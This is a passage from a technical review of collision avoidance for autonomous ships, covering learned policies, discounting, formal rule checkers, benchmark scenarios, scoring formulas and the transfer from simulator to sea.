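After about 4,000 training voyages, the collision rate had dropped to nearly zero. The researchers then tested a head-on meeting and crossings from either side, varying the angles by up to 5 degrees, and reported 100% success in all three. The result for the crossing from port is hard to interpret because the own ship should hold its course in that situation under Rule 17, and the study covers only Rules 14 to 16. The researchers also didn't compare the policy with another controller. In further tests with recorded traffic in and around the Trondheim Fjord, the policy navigated among ships and islands, but the researchers didn't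 assess whether it complied with the COLREGs.

### A policy among ten ships

Four years later, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, trained a policy with three to six target ships and tested it with up to ten. To cope with bad sensor data, their method gives less weight during training to moments when the tracking is unreliable. For three seconds in each of the main tests, the measurements of the other ships became much noisier and arrived two seconds late, while the tracking filter continued to assume normal conditions.

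With three to six targets, the own ship reached its goal without a collision in 91.4% of runs. The rate was 76.5% to 86.1% for four other learned policies and 33.6% for a predictive controller that takes account of the COLREGs. The controller's result is weak evidence about planners in general, because the controller took 298 milliseconds per decision when the ship needed a new command every 100 milliseconds, and its low score may reflect how it was built.

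The 5-point lead over the best competing learned method is also uncertain, as it was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues trained each method five times from different random starting points, and the competing method's success rate had a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points across those runs. This spread may matter more to a shipowner than the average, because a ship would carry only one trained network.

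The researchers also added a safety filter that corrects the policy's commands. Across three to ten targets, it raised the success rate from 83.6% to 93.6%, but COLREGs compliance in head-on and give-way crossing events rose only from 49% to 52%. One reason is probably that the training reward has no term for the COLREGs. It covers progress, collisions, predicted close passes, time, distance from the route and smooth steering. Only the filter accounts for the rules, through a mild preference for turning to starboard. Another reason is that the COLREGs sometimes require conflicting manoeuvres from a ship surrounded by others.

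The boats were two metres long and moved in a square of 32 by 32 metres. For a container ship 175 metres long, the square would scale to 2.8 kilometres, or 1.5 nautical miles, on each side. The policy was penalised for close passes predicted within the next 12 seconds, or about two minutes for the larger ship under the usual scaling rule for ship models. This setup tests whether the policy can escape from a crowd of boats long after the time for proactive avoidance has passed.

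### How far ahead a policy can look

The discount factor, $\gamma$, is the most obvious limit on foresight. If the policy makes a decision every 10 seconds, 30 minutes is 180 steps. With the common value of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 180 steps away has a weight of $0.99^{180}$, or about 0.16. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, is a rough measure of the policy's foresight. An effective horizon of 180 steps needs a discount factor of about 0.994.

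| Discount factor per 10-second step | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 min away | 20 min away | 30 min away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 min | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 17 min | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.9944 | 30 min | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 167 min | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The effective horizon in seconds depends on both the discount factor and the length of a step. Zhang and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.99, but their steps were a tenth of a second long, so their effective horizon was 10 seconds.

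Discounting can make a policy delay a manoeuvre. In the 15-knot crossing, the own ship can slow by 2.6 knots half an hour ahead or by 6.8 knots ten minutes ahead. Suppose the reward includes a one-off penalty proportional to the change of speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty is weighted by 0.30 and counts as only 2.0, less than the 2.6 for slowing early, which favours waiting. With a factor of 0.9944, it counts as 3.5, so the policy should slow early.

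The form of the penalty matters as much as the discount factor. If the penalty grows with the square of the speed change, acting early incurs a smaller penalty even with a discount factor of 0.99. If the penalty instead adds up the speed reduction over every minute below normal speed, waiting incurs a slightly smaller penalty even without discounting, because a reduction of 2.6 knots for 30 minutes adds up to more than one of 6.8 knots for 10 minutes. A designer who wants gentle early changes has to penalise large ones disproportionately.

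A high discount factor also makes learning harder, because the return then depends on many later decisions and becomes noisier. The factor $\lambda$ reduces this noise by shortening the period over which a decision gets direct credit. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei et al., 2025) uses 15-second steps with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$. The effective horizon is then 25 minutes, but $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.891, so direct credit fades after about nine steps, or a little over two minutes. Later events can influence a decision only through the second network's estimate of the return, which has to be accurate long before the danger arises.

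The policy also can't respond to a ship that it doesn't observe. In the 15-knot crossing, the ships approach each other at 21 knots and cover Heiberg and colleagues' sensor range of 1,500 metres in 2.3 minutes. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) uses a range of 8 kilometres, which would give 12 minutes. Half an hour would require a range of almost 20 kilometres (10.6 nautical miles).

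Practice voyages are also often too short. Krasowski and Althoff's simulated ships typically start about nine minutes before their closest approach, and Müller and colleagues' start about eleven minutes before. A policy trained only on such voyages cannot learn what to do 30 minutes before the closest approach, whatever the discount factor.

Simulated traffic may be the most serious limit. Heiberg and colleagues, Krasowski and Althoff, and Zhang and colleagues all trained their policies with target ships that sailed straight or very nearly so. The best forecast for such ships is a straight line, so training does not reward a policy for learning anything more than DCPA and TCPA already provide. A policy could not learn, for example, that westbound ships turn at the pilot buoy, because no ship in the simulator does.

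Replaying AIS tracks in the simulator would help, provided the policy also observes its location and the type of ship it is meeting, or receives a forecasting model's output. The usual objection, that recorded ships don't react to the own ship, is serious in a close encounter but matters much less half an hour earlier, when the other crew would have no reason to react yet.

### Copying navigators

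A designer can avoid writing a reward by having the policy copy people. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the network trains on pairs of observations $s_t$ and the actions $a_t$ that an officer took. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\,|\,s_t),$$

where $\pi(a_t\,|\,s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the officer's action. The method needs no trial and error, but small mistakes accumulate. A policy that steers slightly too close to another ship enters a situation that careful officers never got into, so the records contain no example of how to get out of it. Heiberg and colleagues considered cloning from AIS data and decided against it because such policies tend to generalise poorly.

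Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward the officers seem to have been pursuing. A common version assumes an officer chooses a track $\tau$ with a probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the track's reward, so better tracks are more likely but mistakes remain possible. The program adjusts $R$ until the recorded tracks become probable, then trains a policy to maximise it. The recovered reward might show how much delay officers accept for an extra half mile of passing distance, and the policy could apply this trade-off to situations missing from the records.

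Both methods depend on knowing what the officer was responding to, and AIS records seldom show it. An officer who turns 5 degrees when another ship is 10 miles away may have foreseen a close pass, but may also be correcting for a current or following the planned route. Holding course is even more ambiguous, because the officer may have foreseen no conflict, may have seen one and decided to wait, or may not have looked. Training only on recorded encounters also leaves out the successful early actions that a proactive policy most needs to copy.

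Close encounters between ships are also rare. Krasowski and Althoff searched a month of AIS data (about 30 gigabytes) from three large areas of open sea off the United States and found 49 critical encounters.

Researchers could still look for statistical evidence of early action. They could combine each ship's track with traffic from another day and count how many pairs, at a range of 8 miles, are on course to pass within a mile. If far fewer real pairs are on such courses, officers have probably been acting before that point. The comparison would have to allow for shipping lanes and timetables, which also keep ships apart.

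Simulators offer better records, because researchers can log each order to the helm and stop the exercise to ask what the officer expects the other ship to do. A policy trained to predict both the expectation and the order could learn some foresight. The officers would need to be chosen carefully, because a cloned policy would copy their mistakes, and more than half of the trainees in the experiment described earlier manoeuvred against the regulations.

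### Language models as navigators

*Navigation-GPT* (2025) instead draws on human knowledge through a large language model. The system calls other programs for information about the surroundings, writes the results into a structured prompt, and prompts the model for a decision. The developers adapted the model with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The system reports on the lookout and recommends manoeuvres that follow the COLREGs, so its role is mainly advisory.

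A language model is attractive for proactive avoidance because it can process text. Unlike the forecaster in Murray and Perera's framework, it could take account of a notice that the pilot station has moved. It might also use a radio message or a remark in the sailing directions.

But its foresight depends largely on the programs it calls. If the prompt contains a DCPA that assumes constant course and speed, the advice relies on that assumption, and a fluent explanation can make the number seem more reliable than it is. A fair test would give the model the same traffic with and without the notice and check whether its recommendation changes early enough to matter. *Navigation-GPT* warns that the limitations of language models could lead to dangerous decisions.

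### Penalties, blocked actions and formal guarantees

Even with a penalty in the reward, the policy may break a rule if that saves enough time or if it hasn't learned to avoid doing so. A separate program can prevent this by checking the policy's options and blocking those that would violate the COLREGs. The program needs a version of the rules that a computer can evaluate, and the review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) lists producing one as an open problem.

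Krasowski and Althoff wrote theirs in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The give-way rules in Müller and colleagues' later study have the form

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{encounter}\ \Rightarrow\ \mathbf{F}_{[60,\,135]}\,\text{turn}\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[60,\,210]}\,\text{no collision course}\Big).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in this interval", with the interval given in seconds. Once an encounter has lasted a minute, the ship must turn by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and be off the collision course within 150. One condition for an encounter is that the ships would come too close within seven minutes if both kept their course and speed. The COLREGs contain none of these numbers, so any proof of compliance applies only to the researchers' interpretation of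 the rules.

Krasowski and Althoff's checker calculates which combinations of turning and acceleration lead to a lawful manoeuvre, and the policy can choose only among those. The checker also works out every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes. If a collision becomes likely, an emergency controller takes over.

They compared this method with a policy that had a COLREGs penalty in its reward and with one that had neither. They trained each policy ten times and tested it on 600 constructed two-ship scenarios:

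| Policy | Checker | Reached the goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No COLREGs penalty | None | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| COLREGs penalty | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| No COLREGs penalty | Added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| COLREGs penalty | Added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| COLREGs penalty | Used throughout | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The penalty reduced violations by only about 15%. The count is strict for stand-on ships, since every step off course adds a violation. In the 49 recorded situations, the policy with the penalty broke the rules slightly more often than the one without it, and each policy collided in 2 of 490 runs (0.41%).

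Adding the checker after training almost halved the number of ships that reached their goal. Krasowski and Althoff think the blocked actions forced the policies into situations that were rare or absent in their training. A policy trained with the checker did nearly as well as the unrestricted ones. A shipyard therefore shouldn't expect to buy a trained policy and make it lawful by adding a checker afterwards.

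The guarantee covers only the formalised rules for two power-driven ships in open water, with perfect measurements and no rule in force at the start. The researchers proved compliance with those rules, but showed the absence of collisions only in tests. They also had to tune the time limits and angles by hand, and have not proved that a ship can always satisfy all the rules at once. With a third ship, the COLREGs may require the own ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another, so there is no clear specification to verify.

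Zhang and colleagues' filter searches for the command that meets a set of safety conditions and is closest to the policy's command, which is biased slightly to starboard. In dense traffic there may be no such command, and the filter may then relax the conditions, with a penalty for doing so. This lets it keep working among ten ships, but it no longer guarantees safety.

Müller and colleagues went back to training with a reward, but changed the practice voyages rather than the reward itself. Their program searches for lawful movements of the other ship that make the current policy break a rule, and adds these scenarios to the training. The share of encounters handled correctly rose from 78% to about 90% in random tests, and from 36% to between 72% and 73% in the hardest scenarios. More than a quarter of the hardest encounters still ended in a violation.

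The new policies also reached their goals less often, in about 45% of random tests compared with 75% for the ordinary policy. Part of this gap may be due to the time limit. The voyage was about 10 kilometres, which takes 16 to 22 minutes at the speeds the reward favours, and the simulation stopped after 20 minutes. A ship that made a proper evasive turn could easily run out of time.

None of the three kinds of enforcement encourages a ship to act early to avoid encounters, because a rule that begins "if there is an encounter" is satisfied automatically when there is none. A compliance figure can therefore look good simply because few encounters arose. Müller and colleagues report that the ordinary policy complied in 96% of all random tests, but in only 78% of those with an encounter. Neither measure would distinguish a perfectly proactive ship from one that avoided all others but never reached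 its destination, since both ships would score 100% on the first and have no score on the second.

### Whether any policy acts before an encounter

In *COLREGs-compliant ship collision avoidance strategy based on proximal policy optimization algorithm*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe their policy's behaviour as anticipatory because the ship starts to turn when an obstacle enters its perception range. But the obstacle in that test doesn't move, so avoiding it requires no forecast, and turning as soon as it comes into view is a quick reaction rather than anticipation. The discount factor of 0.95 also gives an effective horizon of only 20 steps.

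Zhao and colleagues' crossing test has a more basic problem, because the coordinates and headings they give have the target approaching from the own ship's port side. That makes the own ship the stand-on ship, yet they present its early turn to starboard as giving way under Rule 15. They also did not compare the policy with any other controller, so the study offers little support for its claims about foresight or the rules.

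Müller and colleagues' results come closer, although they weren't testing for anticipation. They ran each policy on the same 10,000 random scenarios. An encounter arose in 21% of them with the ordinary policy and in 33% to 38% with the policies trained on difficult scenarios. The own ship's steering must therefore have influenced whether an encounter occurred, which is what proactive avoidance is supposed to do.

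This doesn't show that the ordinary policy foresaw encounters and avoided them. It had little practice in dealing with other ships and headed more directly for its goal, and may have stayed clear of them by accident. The order was reversed on the difficult scenarios, where the ordinary policy had encounters in 66% of runs and the others had them in 47% to 50%. Those scenarios were designed to trap earlier versions of the other policies, so a later version could escape just by steering a little differently.

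The simulator also treats an encounter as starting much later than a navigator would. Seven minutes before a collision, two ships at the usual starting speed of 7.5 metres per second are 2.4 miles apart if they are crossing at right angles and 3.4 miles apart if they are meeting head-on. By the 5-to-8-mile estimate, COLREGs duties would already apply at those distances, so a policy could act before every encounter in this simulator and still be too late for stage 1.

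None of these policies has been shown to act proactively, but a simple experiment could test for it. Researchers could start the own ship 20 miles from a future conflict and run the voyage twice, once with the target and once without it. If the own ship's two tracks separate while the target is still more than 8 miles away, the policy is responding early. To find out whether it also anticipates turns, they could repeat the test with a tanker and a ferry that follow identical tracks up to a buoy, where the tanker usually turns and the ferry carries straight on. A policy that treats both the same way until one of them turns has only learned to react early to a straight-line projection of the target's track, which a radar display can already provide.

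Such an experiment is only as reliable as its simulated traffic is realistic, and success in it would not show how the policy behaves on a real ship. *Sim2Sea* (2026) addresses the transfer from simulation to real ships in congested waters.

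## Testing in simulation

Most researchers test a collision avoidance program in a simulator they built themselves, on scenarios they chose, so readers can rarely compare success rates between studies. In 2021 Burmeister and Constapel found no internationally agreed way to validate such programs, and 14 of the 48 publications they surveyed reported tests only of encounters with one other ship. Shared tests are becoming available, but they measure how well a ship gets out of an encounter, whereas proactive collision avoidance is meant to keep it from getting into one.

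### Standard encounters

The best-known shared set of test situations comes from a 1987 doctoral thesis by Imazu and contains 22 cases. According to *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024), cases 1 to 4 involve one target ship, cases 5 to 11 involve two, and cases 12 to 22 involve three.

Such a small set makes it easy to compare methods. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) compared three programs on all 22 cases. Its learned policy avoided every collision. A planner that rules out velocities leading to a collision generally found short, safe paths, but it crossed dangerously ahead of other ships in at least three cases. The third program, which steers by simulated forces of attraction and repulsion, often got stuck alongside another ship and sometimes collided.

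Researchers can also select and adapt cases. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* reports two such cases. In both, a head-on target starts 6 kilometres away and would collide with the own ship after five minutes. The closest distances were 552 and 597 metres.

Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding*, criticise the Imazu set for fixing every ship's position, course and speed, because a small variation can completely change how a program behaves. They also object that in cases with several targets, all the ships would collide at the same point and moment, which is unlikely at sea. The researchers work for DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and certifies them.

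Their replacement has 55 situations, each with one to three encounters. They chose them by studying past traffic, interviewing experienced navigators and analysing how the COLREGs interact. To construct an encounter, the tester decides when the ships should meet and works backwards. If the own ship starts at $\mathbf{p}_O$ with velocity $\mathbf{v}_O$, a target with velocity $\mathbf{v}_T$ will meet it after time $t$ if it starts at

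$$\mathbf{p}_T=\mathbf{p}_O+(\mathbf{v}_O-\mathbf{v}_T)\,t .$$

For the 15-knot crossing in the earlier sections, with $t$ equal to half an hour, this puts the target 7.5 miles east and 7.5 miles north of the own ship. Targets in the same situation can have different meeting times.

DNV intends the set of 55 situations for quick pre-screening. If a program fails any situation, its developers must update it and start again. A pass is much less informative than a failure, because even if the situations were a random sample of real traffic, a program that fails 5% of the time would still have a 6% chance of passing them all. Pedersen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after 10, 100 or 1,000 years of operation, so they want far more simulations than any fixed set can provide.

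### Recorded, random and hostile traffic

AIS records provide realistic routes and timing but few dangerous situations. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) used the same 49 recorded encounters as Krasowski and Althoff. Its simulated ships needed fewer avoidance manoeuvres in these encounters than in generated traffic, and the small number of cases weakened the statistics.

Random generation produces as many cases as the tester wants. DNV's free Ship Traffic Generator varies the bearing, speed and meeting time within chosen limits. It rejects a target ship if its path crosses land or doesn't produce the requested type of encounter. Purely random samples can leave gaps in the range of scenarios tested. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues, 2022) uses Sobol sequences to spread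 samples evenly over the possible values and clustering to group similar scenarios.

Testers can also repeat one situation with different sensor errors. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) ran a crossing and a head-on meeting 1,000 times at each level of position noise. The ship under test used a simplified version of the scenario-based planner described in the section on planning. In the crossing, the average passing distance fell from 358 metres without noise to about 330 metres when the noise had a standard deviation of 8 metres or more. In the head-on meeting, it fell from 374 to about 365 metres.

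A larger problem was how often the own ship changed course. Even with perfect measurements, it made about seven changes of more than 10 degrees in the crossing and about three in the head-on meeting. Løvoll and colleagues attribute the higher number to a weakness in the planner. An officer on the other ship would have trouble working out the own ship's intended course, yet the own ship would have had a perfect score on a test that counted only collisions.

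Random tests spend most of their time on situations that the program handles easily. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for failures. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a policy by reinforcement learning to steer several target ships into a collision with the own ship. The aim is to find the most likely failure, which they write as

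$$\arg\max_{p,i}\ \Pr(p,i)\quad\text{such that the system fails under } (p,i),$$

where $p$ stands for the settings of the simulation and $i$ for what happens during it. The condition on likelihood matters because almost any ship will collide if another chases it hard enough. The reward therefore discourages abrupt turns by the attacking ships.

The attacking policy doesn't need access to the code it is testing, which suits a shipyard that buys navigation software from a company unwilling to reveal its code. Because the policy receives only partial information about what happens in the simulation, it uses a recurrent network to store earlier observations. Sitorus and colleagues found that the policy worked across different types of encounter and that they could make it effective against another version of the collision avoidance system.

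A collision found this way gives the developers something to fix if a competent officer could have avoided it. The share of attacks that succeed is not an accident rate, because real crews don't try to collide.

### MARIN's tests of Robosys's software

MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reported tests of Robosys Automation's navigation software, VOYAGER AI, at the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN). MARIN ran the software on 55 DNV benchmark scenarios, apparently the set by Pedersen and colleagues. Other tests covered fishing vessels, voyages near the shore, random encounters, cases designed by experts and dense traffic from AIS records.

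The assessment covered how effectively VOYAGER AI avoided collisions, whether it complied with the COLREGs, whether the ship resumed its mission after an avoidance manoeuvre, and overall operational performance. MARIN obtained scores for the software, but the article doesn't report them, the number of collisions, the passing distances or the scenarios that caused difficulty, so readers can't tell how well the software performed.

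The article's headline also claims more than its text, which describes the simulator as a testbed that will be able to validate collision avoidance systems "once mature". MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (May 2026) calls it a proof of concept for assessing uncrewed surface vehicles. For that project, MARIN combined the judgement of experienced seafarers with AIS data from two areas. It scored two unnamed systems and examined whether the scores were specific and explainable enough. This note doesn't publish the scores either. In a follow-up project, MARIN and its partners plan to turn the testbed into a framework for certification bodies.

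MARIN and Robosys have worked together since 2018. According to Unmanned Systems Technology (2023), MARIN compared other companies' software with an earlier Robosys product, Voyager 100, and in 2020 the two announced that it would be the benchmark for MARIN's testing. If MARIN developed its idea of good behaviour partly by watching Robosys's software, a later Robosys product might have an advantage, although the 2026 results could still be right. Publishing the tracks would let others check the scores. DNV's scenarios are already public, so competitors could run the same ones.

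### How a program marks a manoeuvre

Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) developed one of the main scoring methods in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*. It marks safety and compliance with each applicable rule separately, from 0 to 100%. The safety mark depends on the passing distance. In their example, it is 100% at or above a preferred distance and falls in straight-line segments to zero at the distance that counts as a collision. An evaluator can also deduct marks for passing ahead of a ship, which is more dangerous than passing behind it at the same distance.

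A give-way ship loses marks for acting late. If it detects the target at range $r_d$ and manoeuvres at range $r_m$, the program multiplies the mark by

$$1-D\,\frac{r_d-r_m}{r_d},$$

where the evaluator chooses $D$, the largest possible deduction. The ship also loses marks if the other crew might not notice what it did. With the default settings, the penalties for a turn of $\Delta\theta$ degrees and a speed reduction of $\Delta v$ from the original speed $v_0$ are

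$$P_\theta=0.5-\frac{\Delta\theta}{60},\qquad P_v=0.5-\frac{\Delta v}{v_0},$$

and neither can fall below zero. If either penalty is below 0.3, the program ignores both. Otherwise it multiplies the mark by $(1-P_\theta)(1-P_v)$.

In the 15-knot crossing, the own ship must give way. Suppose it detects the target 30 minutes before the collision, at 10.6 miles, that the evaluator sets $D$ to 50%, and that a pass of about one mile earns the full safety mark. The ship keeps its speed and turns to starboard:

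| Turn | Range at the turn | Passing distance | Mark after the lateness penalty | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11°, 30 min ahead | 10.6 miles | 1.0 mile | 100% | 34% |
| 13°, 30 min ahead | 10.6 miles | 1.2 miles | 100% | 100% |
| 16°, 20 min ahead | 7.1 miles | 1.0 mile | 83% | 83% |
| 33°, 10 min ahead | 3.5 miles | 1.0 mile | 67% | 67% |

The gentle 11-degree turn made 30 minutes ahead scores 34%, half the score of the large turn made 10 minutes ahead, although both turns give the same passing distance. Slowing by 2.6 knots at 30 minutes has the same effect as the 11-degree turn and also scores 34%. These deductions make sense during an encounter but not in stage 1, before there is a risk of collision.

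The score jumps from 34% to 100% between 11 and 13 degrees entirely because of the cut-off at 0.3. A developer could raise the score by adding two degrees to every early turn, which would hardly affect safety. Anyone using such a formula should publish its settings and test whether changing them alters the ranking of systems.

The formula for head-on meetings has no such cut-off, so a 10-degree turn loses a third of its marks. Woerner and colleagues base the 30-degree standard on common practice, and cite case law that calls for 35 degrees. But almost all the head-on turns in the Norwegian AIS records were smaller than 30 degrees, so the officers who made them would lose marks. Løvoll and colleagues counted any change above 10 degrees as apparent, and admitted that their threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

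For a stand-on ship, the deduction starts at a 2-degree turn and reaches half the marks at 30 degrees, so an unnecessary 5-degree turn lowers the score by about five percentage points. The scoring must also account for why the ship changed course or speed. According to Woerner and colleagues, courts have ruled that holding course and speed includes the normal actions of a predictable voyage, such as slowing to pick up a pilot. A scoring program without data on where the pilot boards would penalise a stand-on ship for slowing there.

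Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, use marks from −1 to 1 instead. A positive mark means that the ship met the requirement, and its size shows by how much. For a requirement that the distance $d(t)$ always exceed $d_{\min}$, such a mark takes the form

$$\rho=\min_t\frac{d(t)-d_{\min}}{d_{\text{norm}}},$$

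where $d_{\text{norm}}$ sets the scale and the program cuts off values beyond −1 and 1. When a rule has several parts, the lowest mark counts, so a large turn can't make up for a close pass.

The method was demonstrated in an encounter where the own ship met one ship head-on while another crossed from port. The own ship had to turn for the first and hold its course for the second, and neither of the other ships manoeuvred. An immediate turn to starboard brought the own ship close to the crossing ship and scored −1.0 under Rule 17. When it instead sailed a full circle before turning to starboard, every score was positive, including 1.0 for Rule 17, although the ship hadn't held its course. The crossing ship had presumably come within seven minutes, the point at which the paper's formula lets a stand-on ship act. The circle may have been safe, but the crews of the other ships would have found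 it hard to predict.

*Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) automatically scored real as well as simulated encounters. The method identified the situations correctly and penalised undesired behaviour, but the study recommends more research into which angles, speeds and distances the COLREGs imply. Pedersen and colleagues point out that neither Woerner nor Hagen, who extended the method in a 2022 thesis, defined an acceptable score. Without a minimum acceptable score, a result of 83% may help compare two programs but can't show that either is safe enough.

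### Why early action scores badly

Most standard tests start too late for proactive avoidance. Pedersen and colleagues' 2023 paper details 20 of the 55 DNV situations, all of which begin 10 to 20 minutes before the closest point of approach. In the simplest head-on case, the ships start 11 miles apart with a closing speed of 44 knots, so they are within 8 miles after four minutes. The simplest crossing in which the own ship must give way starts at 7.5 miles. A 30-minute forecast is of little use in either case, and a forecaster that needs half an hour of past track has none when the test starts.

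Starting an hour ahead would fix the timing but not the scoring. As written, Woerner and colleagues' test for whether the rules apply assumes a risk of collision whenever the predicted passing distance is smaller than the detection range. If the evaluator sets that range at 8 miles, a target due to pass a mile away still counts as a risk. If the own ship changed course slightly at 10 miles and then held steady, the program would treat it as a give-way ship that took no noticeable action, and the penalties for that alone would reduce its mark to 25%. Other scoring programs might find no encounter and give no mark. Neither result shows whether the system prevented the encounter or avoided it by luck.

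The standard set also can't reveal needless course changes. The own ship and each target are always due to reach exactly the same point, so a program that turns away from every ship it detects will never be wrong to turn. At sea, most ships on the radar will pass safely without any action, and the same program would zigzag through ordinary traffic.

Another difficulty is that the other ships in a simulation may not react to the autonomous ship. Target ships follow predefined paths in the scenario format described in DNV's *maritime-schema*. Replayed AIS ships do the same, and their tracks may include reactions to a ship that is no longer there. Suppose a tester replaces a recorded cargo ship with the autonomous ship. In the records, a ferry turned 20 degrees to avoid the cargo ship ten minutes before their closest point. The replayed ferry will make the same turn even if the autonomous ship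 slowed down half an hour earlier. That turn might cause a conflict that a real ferry would not have caused, or prevent one that the autonomous ship is then credited with avoiding.

### Running the same traffic with and without the system

A better test would simulate whole voyages instead of encounters. The tester would run each voyage twice from the same traffic, weather and sensor errors, once with an ordinary collision avoidance system and once with the proactive system added. The tester might count an encounter whenever a target within 8 miles is due to pass less than a mile away within 30 minutes. The tester would have to fix this definition in advance and apply it using the ships' true positions, not the system's own forecasts.

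With invented numbers, the results of 1,000 voyages could look like this:

| | Encounter with the proactive system | No encounter with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter without the proactive system | 50 voyages | 150 voyages |
| No encounter without it | 30 voyages | 770 voyages |

The system reduces the number of voyages with an encounter from 200 to 80, but it also causes encounters on 30 voyages that would otherwise have had none. The totals alone would not show this. The tester should examine these 30 voyages closely, since some of their encounters may be more dangerous than those the system prevented.

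The tester should also count needless changes of course or speed, meaning those the system made for a ship that passed at a safe distance in the run without the system. The tester should report delay and extra distance too, because a ship can avoid nearly every encounter by taking a long detour.

A third run would show whether machine learning helps. In it, the system acts equally early but forecasts other ships by extending their present courses in straight lines. If it prevents as many encounters as the learned forecaster, the benefit comes from acting early and not from learning how ships behave. The learned version should do better mainly near junctions, so the simulated ships must turn where real ships do. Their tracks should come from a later year than the forecaster's training data.

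The traffic could follow recorded tracks while the ships are far apart and switch to a reactive model once they come within about 8 miles. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* describes one in which each ship plans its own avoidance manoeuvres. Its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of ships, from 0.065 seconds per step for one ship to 0.336 seconds for six.

The reacting ships shouldn't all obey the COLREGs perfectly, since real crews don't. DNV's proposed test setup allows target ships that follow the rules fully, partly or not at all. It also allows the targets to use the same software as the own ship, but this could make the software look better than it is, because identical programs may interpret an ambiguous situation the same way, while a crew might interpret it differently.

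Stress testing could use the same pairs of runs. The attacking policy would search for the most plausible traffic in which an early change creates an encounter that would not otherwise occur, rather than for any collision. A good starting point would be a ship that follows a common route to a junction and then continues straight.

### Comparing software with licensed officers

No published study appears to have tested a collision avoidance program and licensed officers in the same simulated scenarios and reported both sets of results. But officers have used related software in simulators. DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* describes a project that tested decision support for navigators on simulated bridges, including a system that warns of uncharted obstacles. MarineLink's *Robosys Automation Receives AMC Search Contract Award to Support ASV Training* (2025) reports that the Australian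 Maritime College uses VOYAGER AI in its bridge simulators, partly to build watchkeepers' trust in it. Neither source gives figures for officers working without the software.

A suitable experiment could use 24 licensed officers, each sailing eight one-hour exercises alone on a simulated bridge. Four exercises would contain a conflict that develops about 50 minutes in, and the other four would contain only ships that pass safely. The software would sail the same exercises with the same radar and AIS data. The officers should not know that the study is about early action, or they might look further ahead than usual.

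The main result would be the share of conflicts each side prevented before the ships came within 8 miles. If the true shares were 40% for officers and 60% for the software, researchers would need about 95 conflicts on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The design provides 96. This calculation treats the exercises as independent, but one officer's four attempts will probably resemble each other, so a larger group of officers would be safer.

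The safe exercises would show how often each side alters course without need. Experienced captains could then judge the plotted tracks without knowing who had steered. Their judgements would help check the scoring formulas, particularly for small early changes. The researchers should include both junior officers and veterans, because the survey by Zarzycki and colleagues suggests that veterans wait longer before they turn. If the veterans seldom acted before 8 miles, the software might still prevent more encounters than they did, but it could not have learned to act that early from them.

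## Testing at sea

Sea trials expose a system to real currents, slow rudders and crews who make their own decisions. But researchers can't test another system in the same traffic, and an officer usually stands by to take over, so even a successful voyage can be hard to interpret.

### From a simulator to a 17-ton vessel

*Sim2Sea* trained a policy by reinforcement learning entirely in a simulator, then ran it without further training on a 17-ton unmanned vessel. Policies often fail at this step because they have adapted to the exact behaviour of a simulated ship, whereas a real ship drifts, responds late and has imperfect sensors.

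The simulator calculates how the water, propeller and rudder move the vessel. The policy trained on two maps, each 2,000 by 2,000 metres. One has a coastline and fish farms, and in the other the vessel has to enter a port through a gap in a breakwater. Each map contains three fixed obstacles and three moving ones, which follow set routes at constant speed and never react to the vessel.

At each step, the program adds up simulated forces that push the vessel away from nearby obstacles and combines the total with the vessel's state and goal. A transformer processes these numbers for the last several steps, because a single measurement can't reveal a current. At 10 knots, a one-knot current from the side carries a vessel about 6 degrees off its heading, which the network can detect only by comparing the vessel's heading with its actual path. A second network processes an overhead map drawn from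 charts, radar and AIS. The policy combines both results and scores 18 possible headings, about 20 degrees apart.

Before the policy chooses, a separate check blocks headings that would soon lead to a collision. If $z_i$ is the score of heading $i$, and $m_i$ is 0 for a blocked heading and 1 for any other, the probability of choosing it is

$$\pi(a_i\,|\,s)=\frac{m_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{z_j}} .$$

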